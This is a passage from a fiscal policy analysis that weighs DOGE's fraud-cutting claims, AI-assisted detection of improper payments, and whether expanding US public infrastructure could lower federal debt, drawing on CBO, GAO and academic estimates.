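In December 2025, Musk called DOGE "somewhat successful" and said he should have worked on his companies instead (Barrow 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’*). Two months later, he told Patel that even obvious waste is hard to cut, because people who would lose payments invent sympathetic reasons to keep them.

His strongest argument is that fraud is large and agencies have little incentive to stop it. He said PayPal had struggled to hold fraud to about 1% of its payments. One percent of federal spending would be $74 billion a year, and GAO's lowest estimate of federal fraud is about three times that. He also described a real weakness in the payment system. Social Security's records listed, by his count, about 20 million people over 115 as alive, and other agencies rely on those records to check whether someone is living.

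Congress has acted on part of this problem. A February 2026 law makes permanent a program in which Social Security shares its death records with the Treasury's system for blocking bad payments. GAO recommended the change in 2022.

Musk's larger numbers have much weaker support. He said GAO had estimated fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars, which is the top of its range. When Patel questioned the figure, Musk guessed that the government could not be more than 90% efficient and concluded that it must lose at least $750 billion a year, which is not evidence of fraud.

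He also said that requiring a budget code on every Treasury payment would probably save $100 billion to $200 billion a year, about as much as all the overpayments agencies have identified. A payment without a code is harder to trace, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

Musk's other defense is that the cuts were meant to buy time until AI and robots could raise growth. The government borrowed about $5.5 billion a day in fiscal 2026. If all of DOGE's claimed $215 billion in savings were real, they would have covered 39 days of borrowing.

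The administration has since turned to fraud. Vice President JD Vance, who leads the effort, said in August that it had identified $230 billion in fraudulent payments and prevented another $56 billion from going out, according to IANS's *Trump administration's fraud drive identifies $230 billion in improper payments* (2026). The $230 billion is more than all the improper payments agencies reported for 2025, and identifying a payment does not recover the money. The $56 billion would be worth about 0.2% of GDP if it were accurate and recurred every year. *JD Vance's War on Fraud* (GovIntegrity, 2026) welcomes the attention but objects that the administration has not committed to measuring whether the government is becoming harder to defraud.

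### Using AI to find errors and fraud

It is best to catch bad payments before they go out, because recovering money from a fraudster is slow and often impossible. AI is promising for this because software can compare a claim with millions of others in seconds.

Fraud is hard to screen for because most payments are honest. Suppose an agency screens a million payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its AI system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 2% of honest payments. It stops 9,000 fraudulent payments and 19,800 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the payments it stops are honest. Staff have to check all 28,800, so cutting staff makes the delays longer.

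The measured gains so far are small next to the deficit. The Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024, less than 1% of a year's overpayments. Improper payments in traditional Medicare fell by $2.9 billion in 2025, but the health department credited better controls on prior authorization, which means checking a treatment against Medicare's rules before providing it. In January 2026 Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in six states. The companies involved get a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse care.

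AI can also help the IRS choose whom to audit. Johnson, who started the agency's research program on this, writes that the IRS uses machine learning to find underreported tax. But an algorithm works best when it can compare a tax return with other records. If a landlord takes rent in cash and nobody else reports it, there may be nothing to detect. Laws requiring third parties to report more payments could therefore raise more money than a better algorithm.

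The choice of target matters too. In 2023, a team including Stanford researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers. The researchers found that selecting returns by total unpaid tax, instead of wrongly claimed credits, would not have produced this disparity.

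DOGE's use of AI went badly in at least one case. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a DOGE programmer used an AI model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The model read only the beginning of each document and valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Current models are much better at reading long documents, but a person still needs to check a decision that could close a hospital service.

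Older automation has done worse harm to people claiming benefits. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system that accused people of unemployment fraud without human review. About 85% of its roughly 40,000 accusations were wrong, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The system used fixed rules, not modern AI, but the same thing could happen if an agency lets software make the final decision.

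### What it would do to the debt

Overpayments of $153 billion were about 0.5% of GDP in 2025. Suppose the government stopped half of them for good from 2027, and the savings grew with the economy. The primary deficit would then be 0.25% of GDP lower each year. CBO expects the average interest rate on the debt to stay close to the growth rate until 2036, so the yearly savings can simply be added up:

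0.25% × 10 years = 2.5% of GDP

Debt in 2036 would be about 117.5% of GDP instead of 120%. The other rows of the table use the same method and assume that every saving is real and costs nothing to achieve.

| Change from 2027 | Saving as a share of GDP | Reduction in debt by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE's claimed $215 billion, saved once | 0.7%, one time | 0.7 points |
| Federal workforce 9% smaller | 0.1% a year | 1 point |
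| One-point rise in voluntary tax payment | 0.14% a year | 1.4 points |
| Half of all overpayments stopped | 0.25% a year | 2.5 points |
| All overpayments stopped | 0.5% a year | 5 points |
| All fraud stopped, at GAO's highest estimate | 1.6% a year | 16 points |
| All unpaid taxes collected | 1.9% a year | 19 points |

The last two rows are limits that no government could reach, and even collecting every unpaid tax would only hold debt at about 101% of GDP. Stopping half of overpayments is ambitious but more plausible. By the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's rule of thumb, it would lower the debt by the same amount as 0.15 percentage points of extra annual growth, somewhat more than the 0.1 points that CBO expects from AI.

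## Building infrastructure

Expanding America's stock of public infrastructure by 10% would cost about $2.2 trillion and might eventually make the economy 1% to 2% larger. At current interest rates, the federal government would collect less in extra taxes than it paid in interest and repairs, so the debt would rise. The projects could still be worth building, because most of the gain goes to households and firms. AI also depends on some infrastructure, such as the power supply for data centers.

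### How roads, pipes and grids raise output

Suppose the bakery's van has to drive around a closed bridge, and the morning deliveries take four hours. When the bridge reopens, they take three. The same van and driver can now deliver a third more bread in the same four hours.

Other infrastructure works similarly. CBO's *Effects of Physical Infrastructure Spending on the Economy and the Budget* (2021) explains that water and sewer lines let builders put more homes on the same land, which makes housing cheaper, and that a better grid can lower the price of electricity and reduce blackouts. A larger port shortens the wait for ships and trucks. Private companies tend to build too little infrastructure because it is hard to charge everyone who benefits.

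The first network usually helps the economy far more than later additions do. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Infrastructure Investment* (2021), Valerie Ramey, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, cites research finding that the Interstate Highway System raised productivity more in industries that relied heavily on road transport. CBO doubts that a large increase in spending on a mature, well-maintained system would do much. Other benefits, such as cleaner drinking water and safer roads, may add little to measured GDP and so do little to lower the debt ratio.

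### The output elasticity of public capital

Public capital is the stock of roads, pipes, schools and other lasting assets that governments own. Its output elasticity is the percentage by which GDP rises when that stock grows by 1%, with private capital and labor unchanged. If the elasticity is 0.1, a 10% increase in public capital raises GDP by about 1%.

The effect of infrastructure is difficult to estimate because rich, fast-growing economies can afford to build more, so infrastructure may look like the cause of growth when it is partly the result. Ramey illustrates the problem with a simulated economy in which the true elasticity was 0.05. When she applied a standard statistical method to the simulated data, she got an estimate of 0.64. David Aschauer's famous 1989 estimate was 0.39.

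*What Have We Learned from Three Decades of Research on the Productivity* (Bom and Ligthart, 2014) combined 578 estimates, from 68 studies, of the elasticity of output with respect to public capital. The estimates ranged from −1.7 to 2.04, according to *Public investment and supply* (Bejarano Carbó, Caswell and Millard, 2026). Study design and publication bias (the tendency of journals to print striking results) explained much of the spread. After correcting for both, Bom and Ligthart put the elasticity at about 0.08 in the short run and 0.12 in the long run.

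Ramey concludes that it is probably between 0.065 and 0.12. The lower figure comes from a study that accounted for growth in research and education. When she removed those controls, the estimate rose to 0.33. But public investment pays for some research and education, so 0.065 is probably too low.

CBO assumes that a 1% increase in nondefense public capital raises GDP by 0.08%. In 2019, GDP was 1.55 times as large as the stock of that capital, so an extra dollar of it raised GDP by 0.08 × 1.55, or 12.4 cents a year. Public capital loses about 3.2% of its value each year to wear and age, which leaves a net return of 9.2 cents. CBO's figure for private capital is 9.8 cents, so the average public project is nearly as productive as the average private one.

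Whether the United States has too little public capital also depends on the elasticity of output to public capital, which is uncertain. In 2018, its nondefense public capital was 64% of GDP. In Ramey's model, the best level is 63% if the elasticity is 0.05, but 150% if it is 0.12.

### How long the gains take

Infrastructure pays off slowly because governments take years to spend the money. CBO modeled a program that provided $50 billion a year for ten years and projected that $339 billion of the $500 billion would be spent by the end of the decade, while 4% would never be spent. States have typically spent about 60% of a highway grant within two years, compared with 6% for ports and waterways.

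Finished projects also take time to raise output, as firms move or reorganize to use them. CBO assumes that 40% of each dollar affects productivity a year after the government spends it, 80% after two years and all of it after seven.

The 2009 stimulus law shows how hard it is to build infrastructure quickly. Congress wanted "shovel-ready" projects, yet states had spent just 11% of the highway money by the end of June 2009 and a little over half by June 2010. Economists still dispute whether the money led to more road building. One study found that each federal dollar raised state highway spending by $2.30, and another found no increase. Ramey reran the data and traced the disagreement to whether the analysis adjusted for state population. With or without that adjustment, she found no rise in highway construction jobs.

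### Would a 10% expansion pay for itself?

At the end of 2025, the public capital stock was worth about $22.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). State and local governments owned $17.4 trillion of it. Expanding the total stock by 10% would therefore cost about $2.2 trillion, or 7% of GDP.

With an elasticity of 0.1, GDP would rise by 1%, or $320 billion a year. The federal government collects about 17% of GDP, so its revenue would rise by about $54 billion. Maintaining the new assets would cost 3.2% of their value, or $71 billion a year, which is more than the extra revenue. If the government borrowed the $2.2 trillion at 3% after inflation, close to what ten-year bonds paid in October, interest would add $67 billion, bringing the total cost to $138 billion a year.

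This leaves out how private firms respond. Once the bridge is open, the bakery may buy a second van. In Ramey's model, an elasticity of 0.1 eventually raises GDP by about 1.9% in full, because firms invest more and people work somewhat more. The table shows federal revenue with and without these responses. Its last column gives the highest interest rate, after inflation, at which the larger revenue figure would cover interest and upkeep.

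| Elasticity | Extra revenue a year, no private response | Extra revenue a year, full private response | Highest interest rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065, low end of Ramey's range | $35 billion | $76 billion | 0.2% |
| 0.08, CBO | $44 billion | $88 billion | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | $54 billion | $104 billion | 1.5% |
| 0.12, high end of Ramey's range | $65 billion | $121 billion | 2.2% |

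None of these would cover the cost at 3%. At 1.4%, the rate the government now pays on its existing debt after inflation, the expansion would pay for itself if the elasticity were at least 0.1 and firms responded fully. Leaving out the warships and military bases included in the stock would lower the cost by about an eighth and bring the most favorable case close to breaking even at 3%. The example also assumes that the new assets start working at once, which makes the result look better than it should.

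A narrower program could do better. The studies Bom and Ligthart reviewed point to an elasticity of about 0.19 for core infrastructure, such as roads and utilities, built by local or regional governments. That stock is smaller, so expanding it by 1% costs less. Federal highway officials have also calculated that spending would bring larger benefits if more of it went to repairing bridges and urban highways and widening urban interstates.

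### Borrowing or cutting other spending

The way Congress pays for infrastructure can matter as much as what it builds. CBO compared two ways of financing its $500 billion program.

| | Congress cuts other purchases | Congress borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP, 2031 | +0.08% | +0.04% |
| Change in GDP, 2041 | +0.12% | +0.05% |
| Change in GDP, 2051 | +0.11% | 0 |
| Effect of the economic changes on the program's net cost over 30 years | Reduces it by about a third | Adds about a quarter |

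CBO estimates that private investment falls by 33 cents for every dollar the government borrows. By 2051 that loss cancels the whole gain in GDP. Interest rates also rise slightly, and even a rise of 0.017 percentage points is expensive on a debt this large. The last row excludes interest on the money borrowed for the program itself, so the full cost of borrowing is higher.

Paying for infrastructure with higher taxes avoids borrowing but can discourage work and investment. In a model that Ramey discusses, each dollar of public investment eventually adds 93 cents to output if taxes have no such effect and 39 cents if they do. Tolls and other user fees are more promising for the budget because they raise money directly from users, while the government usually receives only 17 cents of each extra dollar of output.

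Even in CBO's better case, economic growth recovers only a third of the cost of infrastructure. If Congress can find $2.2 trillion in cuts, using the savings to reduce the debt would lower the debt ratio by about 7 percentage points, while spending them on infrastructure would lower it by only a point or two at first, by raising GDP.

Britain has a better chance of recovering the cost. The OBR's *Public investment and potential output* simulates a permanent increase in public investment of 1% of GDP. Bejarano Carbó and colleagues report that, with an elasticity of 0.1, output is eventually 2.4% higher. British public revenue is about 41% of GDP, so it would rise by about 1% of GDP, roughly the amount of the extra investment each year. From the same gain, the US federal government would collect about 0.4% of GDP.

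British economists are therefore more hopeful. *Public Investment and Potential Output* (Samiri, Caswell and colleagues, 2024) argues that well-chosen public investment can lower the debt ratio in the long run, though probably not within the five years covered by the government's budget rules. Bejarano Carbó and colleagues estimate a British elasticity of 0.112 and calculate that the country should invest about 6% of GDP, compared with a historical average of 3.5%. They call this a reasonable upper bound.

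The 10% expansion of American public capital would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth if the gain arrived over a decade, or 0.2 if firms responded fully. Holding the debt at 100% of GDP takes about 1.5 points of added growth a year. To reach that through infrastructure alone, the country would have to more than double its public capital in ten years, even if firms responded fully.

### What the 2021 infrastructure law has delivered

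The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in November 2021, is the largest recent test. It gave the Transportation Department $545.7 billion. By June 30, 2026, the department had committed 74% of that in binding agreements and paid out 45%, or $244.7 billion (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Payments lag behind the work because states and cities build first and claim the money afterwards. The pace is close to normal. In CBO's model program, the government spends 48% of the first five years' funding by the end of the fifth year.

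Rising construction costs have done more damage than slow payment. The law provided $379.3 billion for highways over five years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Increases in Highway Construction Costs Reduced the Economic Value of Transportation's IIJA Funding* (2026) finds that higher costs reduced the value of the highway money from fiscal 2022 to 2025 by 32%. Costs rose only 0.6% in 2025, but the earlier increases have not reversed. The Bureau calculates that if costs rise another 0.6% in 2026, that year's $78.8 billion will buy only $48 billion of work at 2021 prices. The highway money would then buy about $250 billion of work over the five years.

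The Trump administration has also reviewed projects that the law funds. GAO's *Funding Status* (2026) covers $629 billion that four agencies received from this law and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. The agencies approved most projects, canceled around 800 worth $18 billion, and had not yet decided on about 2,500.

In 2021 the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *CBO Report Shows Infrastructure is More Pro-Growth When It's Paid For*, predicted that the law would raise annual output by 0.05% to 0.1%, or $16 billion to $32 billion in today's economy, and bring in hardly any extra revenue over 30 years. National statistics could not confirm or refute a gain this small, since the latest revision to a single quarter's GDP was about 0.2%. The law's effect on construction is easier to see. Samuels (2025), in *Federal Infrastructure Spending on Transportation*, finds that it increased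 transportation spending, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *State-by-State Impacts of Massive Cuts to Federal Transportation Infrastructure Programs* credits it with more than 140,000 projects.

The law's main road and transit programs were due to expire at the end of September 2026. Congress extended them to December 11, but the extension did not cover all of the money, according to an attorney interviewed in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). A bipartisan House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would provide $580 billion from 2027 to 2031, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). If costs in general have risen as much as highway costs, that would buy about $350 billion of work at 2021 prices.

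### High costs and slow permits

American cities pay some of the highest prices in the world for new subway lines. Federal rules also add to the cost of public works. The Davis-Bacon Act requires contractors on federal projects to pay the prevailing local wage, and "Buy America" rules require domestic iron and steel. Wage rules probably explain only a small part of the high costs. CBO estimated that repealing Davis-Bacon could save about $1 billion a year, compared with the more than $100 billion a year that the 2021 infrastructure law gave the Transportation Department.

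Large projects with federal money usually need an environmental review under a 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act, and opponents can challenge the review in court. If a state has already spent $1 billion on a bridge and a lawsuit stops work for two years, interest at 5% adds about $100 million to the cost. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for the most detailed reviews. Supporters of permitting reform want to go further by limiting lawsuits and combining the approvals that different agencies require. Critics worry that communities would lose their main way to stop a harmful project.

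Building faster would do little for the budget by itself. If reform brought the whole 10% expansion forward by a year, the country would gain one extra year of benefits, worth about $320 billion of GDP. The federal share, $54 billion, would cover ten days of borrowing.

Lower construction costs would help much more. If the country could build at half the price, interest and upkeep on the expansion would fall from $138 billion a year to $69 billion. The extra revenue would then cover both at every elasticity in the table, provided firms responded fully. Permitting reform could lower costs, but it is unlikely to halve them by itself.

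### Electricity for data centers

AI growth also depends on infrastructure. A company can build a data center in a year or two, but a long power line often takes longer because it may need approval from several states and many landowners. If a $10 billion data center waits two years for a connection, its owner pays about $1 billion in interest at 5%, while the chips go out of date. Some companies build their own gas-fired plants to avoid the wait. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists named power shortages among the reasons to expect modest growth from AI.

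An average elasticity is a poor guide to the effect of a bottleneck like this. If a power shortage cut AI-driven growth by half a percentage point a year for two years, GDP would end up about 1% smaller. The whole $2.2 trillion expansion would add about that much before firms responded, and the missing power lines would probably cost far less than the expansion.

Most of the cost would fall outside the federal budget. Private utilities own most of the American grid and recover what they spend through electricity bills, at rates that state regulators approve. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and a substation for one data center. If it spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. If it charges the data center over 20 years and the owner leaves after five, the other customers may have to pay the rest. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring large new users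 to sign long contracts with minimum payments or to pay for their connection in advance, but strict terms make data centers more expensive to build.

A large government building program during the AI boom would also compete with data centers for electricians, steel and transformers, raising construction costs for both.
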